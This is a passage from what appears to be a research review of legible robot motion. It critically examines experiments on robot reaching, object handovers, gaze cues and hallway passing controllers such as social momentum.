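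This experiment is better evidence against exaggerating every movement than against legible motion in general, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the tea-order result. Legible motion doesn't always require swinging wide. Dragan and Srinivasa's model favours the direct path for the middle object of three, so a planner based on it would have made some of the same choices as the hybrid.

It also suggests a limit missing from the model. When Faria and colleagues tested layouts beforehand, people found wide movements more confusing than direct ones if the cups were less than 50 centimetres apart, although the model produces its largest detours for close objects. People holding the cups may have seen the arm from a less helpful angle than someone facing it across a tea counter, and the robot was passing close to their cups.

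### Motion learned from reaction times

A robot can also learn to move legibly without a model of what observers expect. In *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions*, Stulp, Grizou and colleagues (2015) had a robot reach for a coloured button while a person tried to predict which one it would press. As soon as the person felt confident, they pressed a button of the same colour. The robot got a higher reward when the pair finished quickly and correctly, and it adjusted its movements to increase that reward.

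The reward depended on how soon the person recognized the target, although it contained no measure of legibility. In two experiments, people became better at predicting the target early, and the pairs completed the task faster and more reliably. *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (Busch, Grizou and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach in a study with 30 people and a humanoid robot. Motion that the robot had learned with one person was also more legible to others. How well it worked for people in general depended on how the researchers encoded the robot's movements.

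Disagreement among people about how a robot should move matters less with this method, because the robot only needs to learn which movements get a quick and correct response. The drawback is that it first has to try many movements on people, including bad ones.

*Adaptation and Transfer of Robot Motion Policies for Close Proximity Human-Robot Interaction* (Hoang Dinh, Oguz and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a robot that shares its workspace with a person and steers around their hand. The robot began with straight reaches to three targets. For each target, it tried five random variations of the path, and the researchers recorded how quickly and accurately the person responded to each. The learning program then shifted the path towards the variations with better scores. After ten updates, the person had responded to 150 reaches.

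The score gave most weight to accuracy and response time, but it also rewarded smooth movements and paths well separated from those to the other targets. Rewarding separate paths assumes that they make motion more legible, so these results are a less pure test than the button experiments.

In virtual reality, 15 people's response times fell by about 13 percent between the first update and the last. Response time ran until the person's hand reached their own target, so people were both guessing and acting sooner. But anyone who does the same task 150 times is likely to get faster. To separate the effect of practice from that of the robot's learning, Hoang Dinh and colleagues had 14 new people work with both the learning robot and one that always moved in a straight line. Response times fell by about 10 percent with the learning robot and 4.5 percent with the straight-line robot. Nearly half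 of the improvement with the learning robot would probably have happened without any change in its motion.

The learning robot was also harder to work with at first, because it was trying out paths that confused people. It pulled ahead only from the sixth update, by which time each person had responded to 75 reaches. In a test with a real arm and 10 people, response times fell by 19 percent, but the test had no straight-moving robot for comparison, so practice may explain much of the drop.

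Reusing what the robot has learned elsewhere can shorten the training. The researchers collected learned paths from 18 people and used them to estimate good starting paths for a new arrangement of targets. Six people who worked with this pretrained robot improved by about 20 percent over ten updates, compared with 10 percent for six others whose robot started from scratch.

The learned paths often looked like those derived from the observer model. With three targets side by side, the paths to the outer targets tended to bend outward while the middle one stayed fairly straight. When the targets were stacked vertically, one path bent left, another bent right and the third stayed near the middle, but which path went with which target varied between participants. Because a sideways bend has no natural connection with height, the robot and each person seem to have developed their own convention,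 which a newcomer might not be able to read.

### A robot that keeps out of the way

Robots can improve teamwork at a table without making their goals clearer. *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lasota and Shah, 2015) compared a robot that planned its movements around the person with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive robot, people finished the task 5.57 percent faster, and concurrent motion rose by 19.9 percent. The distance between person and robot was 15.1 percent greater, and people said they felt safer and more comfortable.

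The robot's idle time fell by 17.3 percent, while the person's fell by only 2.96 percent. Most of the gain in fluency therefore seems to have come from the robot being delayed less, rather than from people waiting less for information. When two partners keep reaching into the same space, giving the person more room may save more time than helping them guess the robot's goal sooner. A wide swing meant to make that goal legible could even make things worse if the arm passes through the person's work area.

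### When an earlier guess makes the task faster

An earlier guess speeds up a joint task only if the person would otherwise have finished last. Suppose a robot needs 12 seconds to bring a cup, and legible motion lets the person guess the cup's colour after 4 seconds instead of 6. If the person's own work takes 5 seconds, they finish after 9 seconds instead of 11, but the order is ready after 12 seconds either way. If their work takes 10 seconds, the order is ready after 14 seconds instead of 16. A one-second look back at the robot would cancel half of that two-second saving.

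The actual tea task resembled the case with 5 seconds of work, because the robot took longer than the participants and all its reaches lasted equally long. Even if everyone had fully trusted their early guess, a full order would not have been ready any sooner. The total task time that Dragan and colleagues reported covers only the person's share. Their experiment shows that legible motion can free up some of a person's time, but it could not have shown that legible motion helps the pair make more tea.

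Robots near people can't always move faster to make up for a longer path. In the real-arm test of *Legible Shared Autonomy*, for example, the arm was limited to 5 centimetres per second. If a robot is already at its speed limit and finishes last, every extra centimetre of path delays the whole task.

The button-pressing task was much more favourable to legible motion. The person had nothing to do until they knew the colour, and then needed only to press a button, so guessing sooner almost always meant responding sooner. Rewarding the robot for the pair's overall speed also encourages a detour only while it saves more time than it adds. Legible motion offers less benefit in many jobs, because people can do something useful while they wait or already know which part the robot will fetch.

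Legible motion may be more useful in furniture assembly. In *DECAF* (2024), ten people assembled a chair alone and with a robot. The whole assembly took less time with the robot, but joint actions such as carrying the frame took longer than when one person did them alone. Users typically had to stop and watch the robot to understand what it would do next, and they moved more slowly near it. Legible motion might shorten those pauses, though the experiment didn't compare types of motion.

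For an early guess to lead to an early finish, the person also has to want to go faster. The students in Chang and colleagues' study had no deadline and seemed to enjoy pouring together, so they had little reason to hurry. The researchers suggested repeating the task with time pressure and with other work to do.

More recent tabletop experiments have given people different jobs. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised an arm that placed shapes in coloured holes, and in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, people steered an arm with a game controller. Both test whether legible motion helps someone guide a robot. Neither gives the person a separate part of the work to start early, so, like the tea-order experiment, they leave open how much time legible motion saves when the robot is waiting for the person.

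## Handover experiments: knowing when and where to take the object

A robot's movements can help people time a handover, the transfer of an object between a robot and a person. People no longer grab the object too early when the robot clearly changes from carrying it to offering it, and they reach sooner when the robot looks towards where the handover will happen instead of at the floor. It is less clear whether movement helps people realize that the robot is offering them something, because participants usually know that it will before the experiment starts.

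### What the receiver has to work out

In a handover, the robot is already holding the object, and the receiver has to work out whether the robot is offering it, when they can take it, and where to put their own hand. This differs from guessing which cup a robot will pick up, where the person has to choose between a few visible goals.

Handovers also require more precise timing than guessing tasks, where an earlier correct answer is always better. A person who reaches for the object too early pulls on it while the robot is still gripping it, and reaching late keeps the robot waiting.

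*Toward Seamless Human–Robot Handovers* (Strabala, Lee and colleagues, 2013) describes a handover as an agreement between two partners, first on what object will change hands, then on when and where. The partners reach this agreement partly by moving towards each other and partly through social signals such as glances.

This structure comes from studies of people handing things to each other. In one, five pairs passed household objects such as cups, books and pens. Givers carried the object with both hands 66 percent of the time, although none of the objects was heavy. Just before stopping in front of the receiver, they let go with one hand and reached out with the other. Strabala and colleagues interpret the two-handed grip as a sign that the giver is not yet offering the object, though this grip may just be steadier. Givers usually began to reach before they had stopped walking, but not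 if the receiver was looking elsewhere, which suggests the reach was partly a signal.

In 89 percent of cases in a second study, the cues just before a reach predicted when it would start. People can therefore often tell that a handover is coming before either hand moves. A robot that only extends its arm leaves out these earlier cues.

### Spatial and temporal contrast

HERB, the robot from the 2013 reaching videos, had trouble handing out drinks at a public demonstration in 2010. It picked up a bottle, turned towards the visitors, said "Please take the drink" and waited for someone to pull. If nobody pulled within ten seconds, it dropped the bottle in a bin. In *Using Spatial and Temporal Contrast for Fluent Robot-Human Hand-overs*, Cakmak, Srinivasa and colleagues (2011) analysed 147 attempts. Visitors new to the robot took the drink in 29 of them, but they tried too early in 15 of these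 handovers and needed a prompt from the demonstrator in seven. Only the other seven went smoothly, and another 28 drinks went in the bin.

HERB's pose did not look like an offer, and its movement did not signal when to take the bottle. To make the offer recognizable, Cakmak and colleagues proposed spatial contrast, which means offering the object in a pose unlike those the robot would use for other actions, such as carrying it. To signal the timing, they proposed temporal contrast, a clear change from the carrying pose to the offering pose.

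To find a distinctive offering pose, researchers showed 50 people pictures of a simulated HERB robot holding a drink in 15 poses. Participants chose whether the robot was carrying the drink, handing it over, looking at it, showing it to someone or doing something else. Handing over was the most common answer for only four poses, all with the arm extended.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which HERB drove up to each of 24 seated people and gave them eight drinks. Half of the participants watched the robot approach. The other half were busy with a computer task in which they pressed a key for every letter except X. The robot used each combination of spatial and temporal contrast twice.

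| Carrying pose | Offering pose | Contrast | People who tried to take the bottle too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm tucked in | Arm extended | Spatial and temporal | 0 |
| Arm almost extended | Arm extended | Spatial only | 9 |
| Arm tucked in | Arm half extended | Temporal only | 0 |
| Arm almost half extended | Arm half extended | Neither | 3 |

Temporal contrast significantly reduced how long people waited between touching the bottle and getting it. Without it, some people grabbed the bottle while HERB was still driving and held on until the robot let go. Others gave up and then waited longer than necessary before trying again.

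Spatial contrast had no significant effect on either partner's waiting time. Cakmak and colleagues acknowledge that it had little chance to help in this experiment, because participants knew that HERB would bring them drinks and the robot did nothing else. They didn't need to work out whether the robot was offering the bottle, only when they could take it. Extending the arm during the approach made this harder, because it looked like an offer before the robot was ready. The nine early attempts suggest that the pose did convey an offer, but too early.

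Temporal contrast may have let people wait with a hand free instead of on the bottle, which is a narrower benefit than faster handovers. HERB's own waiting time, from being ready to let go until the person took the bottle, did not fall significantly. The person's waiting time was measured only from when they touched the bottle, so it left out any time they spent waiting for the arm to stop before reaching. A free hand can still be useful to someone with other work. The busy participants missed an average of 2.54 letters with temporal contrast and 3.05 without it, although this is a small difference among 12 people.

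### Where the robot looks

A robot with a head can also use its gaze to cue the receiver. In *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014) had a PR2, a two-armed robot with a movable head, hand water bottles to 102 people, 96 of whom they included in the analysis. As the arm moved forward, the robot either kept looking down at the floor, looked at the place where the handover would happen, or looked at that place and then up at the person's face.

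The arm always took about 2 seconds to reach the handover position. People began reaching after an average of 2.54 seconds when the robot looked at the floor and 1.91 seconds when it looked at the handover position (p < .005). When it looked at both the handover position and the person's face, the average was 2.26 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either. These times come only from each person's first handover, because people were faster by the second.

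Moon and colleagues suggest that the robot's gaze told people where the handover would take place. They doubt that it told people whether there would be one, since participants already knew this and the arm made it obvious. But *Human Preferences for Robot Eye Gaze in Human-to-Robot Handovers* (Faibish, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2021) reports that a follow-up to Moon's experiment found that people reached even sooner when the robot looked at their face throughout. Looking at someone's face doesn't show them where the bottle will be, so the gaze may instead have worked as a cue to begin, and a robot staring at the floor may have seemed unready.

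If so, it is puzzling that the robot's looking at the position and then the face did not help more. Moon and colleagues suspect some people paused to look back at the robot. Zheng, Moon and Gleeson (2014), in *Human behavioural responses to robot head gaze during robot-to-human handovers*, examined videos of 97 people frame by frame and confirmed that the robot's gaze affected when people reached. The robot's gaze also affected where people looked, which Zheng and colleagues say explains some of the unexpected results.

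People's preferences did not match their reach times. Each of Moon's participants compared two kinds of gaze. Of the 32 who saw both gaze cues, 21 preferred the one that included a look at the face, although people had reached soonest when the robot did not look at their face. None of the preferences was significant at the 5 percent level, and people tended to choose whichever handover came second. Twelve people noticed no difference between the two handovers.

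Faibish and colleagues found much clearer preferences when the robot was the one receiving the object. They showed videos to 72 people and had another 72 hand objects to a robot with eyes on a screen. Both groups preferred the robot to look at the giver's face, then the hand, then the face again (p < .0001), and thought this communicated the timing best. The object's size and fragility made no detectable difference. But the researchers told the video viewers to pay close attention to the robot's eyes, which people wouldn't necessarily do at work.

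In *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication*, Admoni, Dragan and colleagues (2014) used a robot's gaze to show people where to put the object it was handing them. They point out that handovers draw attention to the robot's hand and away from its eyes, so people could easily miss the cue. Having the robot hold on to the object until it had finished looking made the handover longer, and this delay led more people to notice the gaze and follow it.

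A robot's gaze can affect when people reach for an object it is handing them, but the studies differ on which gaze is best. The effect may not extend to robots that receive objects. In one experiment with a receiving robot, researchers found no evidence that its gaze affected when people began the handover. Reaching earlier isn't always better. With the gaze that led to the earliest reaches, people began reaching on average 0.11 seconds before the PR2's arm had stopped. Moon and colleagues warn that people might pull on an object before a robot is ready to release it, as happened with HERB.

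### How quickly the robot should respond

People also care about how promptly the robot itself moves. In *Relative importance of spatial and temporal precision for user satisfaction* (Koene, Remazeilles and colleagues, 2014), seven people posing as car mechanics exchanged a flashlight with a robot arm while bending over an engine, reaching up to a raised car or lying underneath one. The arm moved at five speeds, from about a quarter of the speed of a human reach to roughly the same speed.

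Across 840 handovers, faster movement received more top ratings for ease, comfort and satisfaction, but fewer for safety. The ratings were more closely related to the timing of the robot's movement than to how far from the person's hand it stopped. Koene and colleagues conclude that designers should focus more on speed than on precision.

That comparison favoured timing, though, because the researchers deliberately varied the robot's speed over a wide range, while its position errors varied only by accident. If people could correct most of those errors by moving their hand a little, the errors were unlikely to be strongly related to the ratings. When participants lay under the mock car and could move less, speed had little effect on the ratings, and position errors were more closely related to the ratings than in the other two postures.

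Leusmann, Felder and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Preferred Robot Reaction Times for Human-Robot Handovers*, looked for the best moment for a robot to start moving when a person hands it something. Twenty people each gave a bottle to a robot arm 40 times. The arm always made the same movement but started at one of five times, on average between 2.4 and 6 seconds after a chime signaled the person to begin. People then rated whether it had moved too early, too late or at the right time.

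The preferred time was 3.38 seconds after the chime, the point where a straight line fitted to the ratings crossed "right time". The line explained only 28 percent of the variation. The 3.38 seconds includes the time people needed to pick up the bottle, so it is not an ordinary reaction time. The arm then took another 4.62 seconds to reach the handover position. Leusmann and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research in which people receiving objects from a robot preferred a time of 0.43 to 0.63 seconds. A different robot or a different starting point for the clock might explain much of the difference.

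People could tell that the robot had moved too late, but the start time had no significant effect on their ratings of fluency (p = .356). It did affect ratings of competence and trust overall, although these ratings did not differ significantly between any two start times.

Many robots move so slowly that they, rather than the person, delay the handover. In *Timing-Specified Controllers with Feedback for Human-Robot Handovers* (Kshirsagar, Ravi and colleagues, 2022), people tuned a robot that had to hand them each mock vaccine vial within a set time. In pilot trials, people reached the handover position well before the robot and waited there, so an earlier cue would not have made those handovers faster.

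The researchers then tested two ways of letting people specify the timing, with 30 participants in each experiment. One let them set a pause, after which the robot moved to their hand as quickly as it could. This led to fewer failed handovers and a better experience than a standard controller. The other let them set a maximum time but favoured smooth, slower movement, which did not help if the vial arrived too late. It led to more failures than the standard controller.

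### Separating early information from good timing

When a robot moves early, it gives the person information and also changes when the object arrives. In *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers*, Keenan and Dessing (2025) partly separated these effects in virtual reality. A simulated robot arm brought a small peg to one of four positions, and twenty-four people took it with a handheld tool.

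In one condition, the robot moved first, so people could see where the peg was going before they reached. In another, the robot waited for the person to start and then matched their progress, so that both arrived at the same time. People's reaches were quicker and straighter when the robot moved first. This suggests that more than good timing mattered, because timing alone should have made matched arrival work at least as well. The robot's movement might have prompted people to reach earlier simply by signaling them to start, but that doesn't easily explain why their reaches were straighter.

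In another condition, the robot brought the peg to wherever the person moved the tool, so the person did not need to know where the peg was going. People did nearly as well as when the robot moved first. But they always did this condition last, so practice may have helped.

In another experiment, the robot turned the peg to the angle at which people would take it. When it turned the peg only in the second half of its movement, people took longer to reach and missed more often than when it turned the peg throughout. Turning the peg before the movement began did not clearly help further. People seem to need to see the angle in time to adjust their reach, but seeing it earlier may not help.

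Keenan and Dessing also found that people picked up the peg more easily when the arm slowed smoothly at the end. A movement that sped up and slowed down twice had much of this benefit, although it wasn't especially humanlike. A peg that has almost stopped is easier to catch, whether or not the person can predict where it is going.

These results suggest that showing people where and how to take an object has benefits beyond those of good timing. They come from exploratory experiments with a virtual peg, so they need confirmation with real robots. They also don't show that people benefit from learning that the robot intends a handover, because participants knew this in advance, as they did in the experiments with HERB and the PR2. The best evidence that conveying intent matters is still HERB's public demonstration, where visitors left drinks in its hand even though someone had told them what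 it would do.

### Handovers during other work

*Hand Over or Place On The Table?* (2025) reports that people who were multitasking gave direct handovers lower ratings. If the robot can't put the object down, the paper recommends that it wait until the person is free.

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Object Handover in a Robot Crafting Assistant*, tested software that used a person's posture to determine when a robot should approach, extend its arm and withdraw it. They had trained the software on earlier sessions in which a hidden operator controlled the robot. In the test, twenty people spent about an hour building and painting a birdhouse while the mobile robot brought them materials and took back what they no longer needed.

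The software's timing decisions were at least 98 percent accurate on recordings of those sessions. In the new sessions, an observer rated 574 handovers with 16 of the participants and judged 37 percent bad and 46 percent good. During painting, 15 of the 20 people experienced at least one noticeable timing error. The robot often mistook gluing or painting for a request and interrupted. It also stopped monitoring the person once it began to withdraw its arm, so it couldn't respond if the person held out something to return.

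People rated fluency at 3.53 on average in the software's sessions and 3.89 in the operator's. Tian and colleagues report a significant difference, but they used a test for paired ratings even though the two groups had different people in them. The operator also considered the layout of the table, the progress of the work and each person's habits, while the software could use only posture.

Even a perfectly legible arm movement would not have made those interruptions welcome, but it might have let people see the mistake sooner and wave the robot away. Tian and colleagues recommend making the robot's observations and plans clearer so that people can correct it.

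## Navigation experiments: passing a robot in a hallway or open space

In a hallway, people walk more smoothly past a robot that moves to one side early than past one that heads straight for its destination. The best evidence comes from two laboratory studies published in 2026, with 90 people in total. The benefit persisted when people were distracted. It is less clear whether this is because people could read the robot's intention, since a robot that moves aside early also leaves them more room.

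### Why the passing side matters more than the destination

Two people walking towards each other in a hallway only need to settle who goes on which side, whereas a person working at a table with a robot arm may need to know which object it will pick up. If both people step to the same side of the hallway, they may block each other several times before getting past. *Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem with robots that drove around a computer science building at the University of Texas at Austin. In the most common conflict, a robot and a person stopped face to face instead of passing each other.

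A robot's destination is also easy to guess in a corridor, because it is usually the far end. The efficient path straight along the corridor already makes this clear, so motion that is legible about the destination is the same as predictable motion. It doesn't show on which side the robot will pass.

Pedestrians can also change what the robot should do. If a pedestrian moves left, the side on which the robot planned to pass may become the wrong one, whereas someone watching an arm reach for a cup doesn't affect which cup it should take. A robot that sticks to its first choice can therefore end up in the person's way even if it signals that choice clearly.

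### Social momentum

*Social Momentum* (Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper, 2018) presents a navigation method that makes clear how a robot will avoid people, rather than where it is going. The robot estimates from people's movements how they are likely to pass, then moves in a way that reinforces what they seem to expect.

To see how this works, imagine a line from the robot to an oncoming person. The line turns counterclockwise as they pass if each keeps to the right, and clockwise if each keeps to the left. Angular momentum measures how strongly their current movements are turning the line. Leaving out a constant factor, it is:

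L = x·v_y − y·v_x

Here x and y are the person's position relative to the robot, and v_x and v_y are the person's relative velocity. The sign of L shows which side they are on course to pass on, and its size shows how clearly their movements favour that side.

Suppose the robot and a person are 4 metres apart and heading straight for each other at a combined 1.5 metres per second. L is zero, and neither side is favoured. If the robot starts drifting to its right at 0.2 metres per second, L becomes 4 × 0.2, or 0.8. If neither changed course again, they would pass about half a metre apart. The robot chooses movements that make L larger without changing its sign, so when the person begins to favour one side, the robot exaggerates its movement towards the other side.

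In simulations, the method produced paths that wound around each other less than those from common collision-avoidance methods. Mavrogiannis, Thomason and Knepper also found evidence in a user study that such simpler patterns make it easier for observers to infer what is happening. This supports the method only indirectly, because watching several walkers is different from walking among them.

Exaggerating the passing side also takes up space. In *Winding Through*, Mavrogiannis, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) note that people perceive social momentum positively but that it can be undesirable in a dense crowd, where the robot has little room to manoeuvre. Their controller instead rewards progress in passing people on either side, measured by how far the line between robot and person has turned, which is about half a turn for a complete head-on pass. Switching sides partway would undo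 some of this progress, so the controller tends to stay on one side.

The new controller ran on a self-balancing robot that crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre space while three members of the research team walked through it. In 60 trials, 20 for each of three controllers, the robot kept further from people with the new controller than with one trained by reinforcement learning, and it reached its goal about as quickly. The walkers praised the new controller's expressiveness, but also the predictability of the reinforcement learning controller. Because they belonged to the research team and had instructions to treat the robot as a walking human, the test provides little evidence of how strangers would respond.

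### Five controllers in one hallway

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis compared passing-side legibility with destination legibility in the first study of *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*. They recruited 45 people from a university and built a hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Participants pretended to be factory inspectors and walked between the two ends to put coloured stickers on easels. A wheeled robot travelled in the opposite direction, so they met it head-on each time.

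Everyone met the robot under five controllers, in an order that the researchers balanced across participants:

- With functional motion, the robot headed for the far end and avoided collisions, with no term for legibility.
- With destination-based legibility, it favoured movements that made the far end more probable as its goal.
- With fixed passing-side legibility, it steered towards a side that the researchers had assigned at random.
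- With adaptive passing-side legibility, it predicted which side the person would take and steered towards the other.
- With social momentum, it exaggerated whichever passing side was emerging.

The researchers measured conflict-resolution time, which is how long before their closest approach the robot and person had secured a comfortable clearance. At each moment, the researchers calculated how close the two would come if both kept their current velocity. The clearance counted as secured once this predicted distance between their centres reached 0.8 metres and did not fall below it again. The researchers also estimated the robot's share of the avoidance by comparing how much the robot's and the person's velocity changes had each reduced the conflict.

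| Controller | Conflict-resolution time | Robot's share of the avoidance | Competence (1 to 9) | Discomfort (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 | 2.52 |
| Adaptive passing side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 | 2.30 |
| Fixed passing side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 | 2.95 |
| Functional | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 | 2.53 |
| Destination-based | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 | 3.09 |

All three passing-side controllers resolved conflicts significantly earlier than the other two controllers, and social momentum did so earliest. People walked at about 1.1 metres per second and the robot's top speed was 0.33 metres per second, so 1.63 seconds corresponds to a gap of a little over 2 metres between them. At 0.28 seconds, the person and the robot were almost side by side.

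People also changed speed less abruptly with the three passing-side controllers. Their average acceleration was significantly lower with all three than with functional or destination-based motion, and did not differ significantly among the three. It was highest with destination-based motion. The amount of unnecessary turning people did was not significantly different among the five controllers.

Participants rated social momentum and the adaptive controller as more competent than the other three. They also found both less mentally and physically demanding than destination-based motion. Some said the robot using destination-based motion took the same path as they did or ignored where they were. The adaptive controller caused significantly less discomfort than the fixed and destination-based ones.

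However, people's ratings of how well they could tell where the robot wanted to go did not differ significantly between controllers. The question's wording may explain this, because people in a hallway already know where the robot is going, whichever side it passes on. The result therefore doesn't show that the passing side was equally clear with every controller. But the study included no other question about what people had inferred, so there is no direct evidence that they recognized the side sooner.

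Goyal and colleagues turned to the timing measure after the questionnaire had shown no difference. They found the same ranking for clearances between 0.6 and 1 metre, which makes it less likely that they picked a favourable threshold by chance. A new study still needs to confirm the result because they chose the measure after seeing the questionnaire results.

### Signaling or giving way

Goyal and colleagues interpret a longer conflict-resolution time as a sign that the person recognized the passing side earlier. But a robot that moves far enough aside resolves the conflict early by itself, even if the person keeps walking straight and never looks up.

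The measure also favours social momentum. For a robot and one person, the predicted distance at the closest point equals the size of L divided by their relative speed. In the earlier example, this is 0.8 divided by 1.5, or about half a metre. A controller that increases L will therefore usually score well on the timing measure, whether or not people understand its motion. Encounters in which the two pass less than 0.8 metres apart never meet the threshold, so a low average could mean either that they passed closely or that they settled late on which side to pass.

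Even with social momentum, people did about three quarters of the avoiding, which suggests that the robot moving out of the way was not the whole explanation. The robot's early movement may have helped people choose a side, although it could also have made the choice easier just by opening a wider gap.

Destination-based legibility is a poor comparison for separating the two explanations because it rewarded the robot for keeping to the straight path. This probably made the robot less likely to move aside, and the robot did the smallest share of the avoidance under this method. The study therefore shows that destination-based legibility works badly in a corridor, but not that it would also work badly where there are several possible destinations. Functional motion is a better comparison because it had no reward for going straight.

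The person and robot passed each other on the locally customary side in 69 percent of all encounters. The share was 81 percent with destination-based motion and 76 percent with functional motion, where the person mostly determined the side. It was about half with the fixed controller, which chose the side at random. People still walked more smoothly with the fixed controller than with functional motion, so the benefit of signaling did not depend on the robot following local custom.

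The fixed controller did not improve people's opinions, though. They gave it the same average competence rating as functional motion, and some complained that it didn't adapt to how they walked. The adaptive controller resolved conflicts no earlier than the fixed one, but people found it more competent and less uncomfortable. Clear sideways movement seems to be enough to make walking smoother, while people's opinions seem to depend more on whether the robot accommodates them. To separate the effects of signaling and giving way, researchers would need to compare robots that leave the same amount of room but differ in how early they show which side they will pass on.

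*Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that people like to see a robot respond to them. A delivery robot drove down the middle of a mock apartment hallway and moved to its left when an oncoming person was 8 metres away, roughly five seconds before they would meet. The researchers compared this with three behaviours in which the robot drove on the left from the start and either kept a constant speed, slowed down or stopped when it came within 1.2 metres of the person.

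Forty-two employees of the company that built the robot tried all four behaviours. They rated the early lane change as significantly safer (an average of 5.15 out of 7) and smoother (5.49) than the others. They also thought it more polite than keeping a constant speed or slowing down, but not significantly more polite than stopping. The lane change did not make people walk faster.

If people only wanted to know the passing side early, the robots that were already on the left should have done at least as well. In interviews, some participants said they felt reassured when the robot visibly responded to them. In a pilot with ten people, some were anxious about a robot that stayed on one side throughout, because they couldn't tell whether it would suddenly move. Changing direction may therefore show people that the robot has detected them, which staying on one side doesn't. But the robot that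 changed lanes also ended up 20 centimetres closer to the wall, and the extra room could explain some of its advantage.

The pilot also showed that a signal can come too early. Participants found the robot uncomfortably close if it waited until it was 6 metres away to move aside, but some were confused when it moved aside at 10 metres. At a blind corner, where the robot couldn't detect people from far away, the researchers found no clear advantage for the lane change. Preferences varied, and many participants barely noticed a difference between the behaviours.

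Goyal and colleagues cite 2006 experiments by Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt in which a robot invaded people's personal space when it passed too close but looked inefficient when it made very wide detours.

### Distracted pedestrians

In their second study, Goyal and colleagues tested whether legible motion still helps people who are distracted. Another 45 people did the sticker task while listening to a passage through earbuds and answering comprehension questions on a phone. The robot used functional motion, adaptive passing-side motion and social momentum with each participant.

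The listening task did occupy participants. They rated the mental demand at 8.58 on average, compared with 4.14 in the first study, and they walked at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. Of the participants, 91 percent answered all the questions correctly.

Conflict-resolution time was 2.35 seconds with social momentum, 1.78 with the adaptive controller and 0.81 with functional motion, and all three differed significantly. Social momentum's lead over functional motion was 1.54 seconds, similar to the 1.35 seconds in the first study. People's acceleration was lower with both legible controllers than with functional motion, but only the difference for social momentum was significant.

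With distraction, the ratings no longer differed significantly between the three controllers, perhaps because distracted people noticed less about the robot. This does not show that distraction removed the controllers' effect on ratings. The researchers tested directly whether distraction changed the differences between controllers and found no evidence that it did for any measure, including the ratings. The differences in ratings may have been about the same size with and without distraction, even though they were significant only without it.

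The researchers expected legible motion to help distracted people more than undistracted people, but the results did not support this. In an exploratory analysis, social momentum's advantage over functional motion grew with walking speed. Among distracted people, the difference in acceleration was 0.12 metres per second squared at the 25th percentile of walking speed and 0.25 at the 75th. Among undistracted people, the difference was significant only at the 75th percentile (0.17). The overall test of whether speed and distraction together changed the effect was not significant, so this pattern is only a possibility for future research to test.

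The comparison between distracted and undistracted people is also weaker than the comparison between controllers. The undistracted group came from the first study, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups. The undistracted participants had also met five controllers instead of three. The distracted group resolved conflicts earlier even with functional motion, and their slower walking explains only a small part of the difference. They may have kept further away from the robot because they knew they weren't watching it closely, or the two groups may have differed in other ways.

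Each person in the distracted group met all three controllers, so the evidence that social momentum helped in that group doesn't depend on the earlier participants. However, the evidence is tied to a setting where the robot was slow enough to be fairly easy to avoid, it met one person at a time, and people knew it would come towards them on every crossing. *But where are you going* brings together studies of people who work around mobile robots in real workplaces, which are less orderly.

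### Head turns in hallways

A robot can show which side it will pass on before it changes course, without taking up any space, by turning its head, projecting an arrow or using a light. Hart and colleagues first ran an experiment without a robot to find out how much pedestrians rely on each other's head turns. Two of the researchers walked straight towards people in a busy student building and looked either towards the side they were about to pass on or towards the other side.

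Conflicts occurred in 30 percent of the 43 encounters in which the researcher looked the right way, and in 49 percent of the 73 in which the researcher looked the wrong way (p = .045). An encounter counted as a conflict if the two bumped, brushed against each other or had to shift aside at the last moment. Most of the difference came from quick sideways shifts, which rose from 12 to 33 percent. The walkers and the observer who recorded the conflicts were all authors of the study, so their expectations could have influenced the result.

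Hart and colleagues then gave a robot an animated head on a monitor. In a hallway 1.85 metres wide, the robot turned its head towards the side it would take when a person was 4 metres away, and began to move aside at 2.75 metres. By then it was usually too late for the person to respond to the movement. The robot always moved to its left, against the North American custom of passing on the right. In preliminary tests, moving this late and to the left had led to a conflict every time, so people who avoided one had probably used the head turn.

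Eight of the 16 people who saw the head turn came into conflict with the robot, defined as coming within a metre of it, compared with all 11 who saw a flashing turn signal instead. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about .006. Questionnaire answers did not differ significantly between the groups.

This design separates the effect of signaling from the effect of giving way better than the hallway studies of legible paths do, because the robot moved aside only after it had signaled. But the robot carried the monitor only when it used the head turn, so people may have reacted to the presence of a face rather than to the direction it turned. If the face merely prompted people to step aside in a random direction, about half of them would still have avoided a conflict. A group that saw the head facing forward would have shown whether the direction of the head mattered.

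Where a robot turns its head may also matter. Hart and colleagues describe a video survey by Khambhaita, Rios-Martinez and Alami (2016) in which a robot looked towards where its path would take it four seconds later. Viewers were significantly better at telling which branch of a T-junction it would take than when it gave no such cue. Eye contact may show that someone has noticed you, but it doesn't show which way they will go. In a 2018 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, eye contact from virtual pedestrians did not significantly help people work out how to cross paths with them.

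### Path cues in open spaces

A robot's destination matters more in open spaces than in hallways, because the robot may be heading for any of several people. A restaurant customer, for instance, may want to know whether a robot waiter is coming to their table or the next one. Paths also cross at more angles in open spaces, as in a virtual path-crossing experiment on perceived safety by Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch (2012).

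Amirian, Abrini and Chetouani (2024), in *Legibot*, designed a planner for this situation. The robot first works out the path it would normally take to each customer. It then favours a path whose direction resembles the one to the right customer and differs from those to the others. A legible arm similarly swings away from the wrong cup, but this planner also considers the customer's 120-degree field of view. It counts only the parts of the path within that field and encourages the robot to stay inside it.

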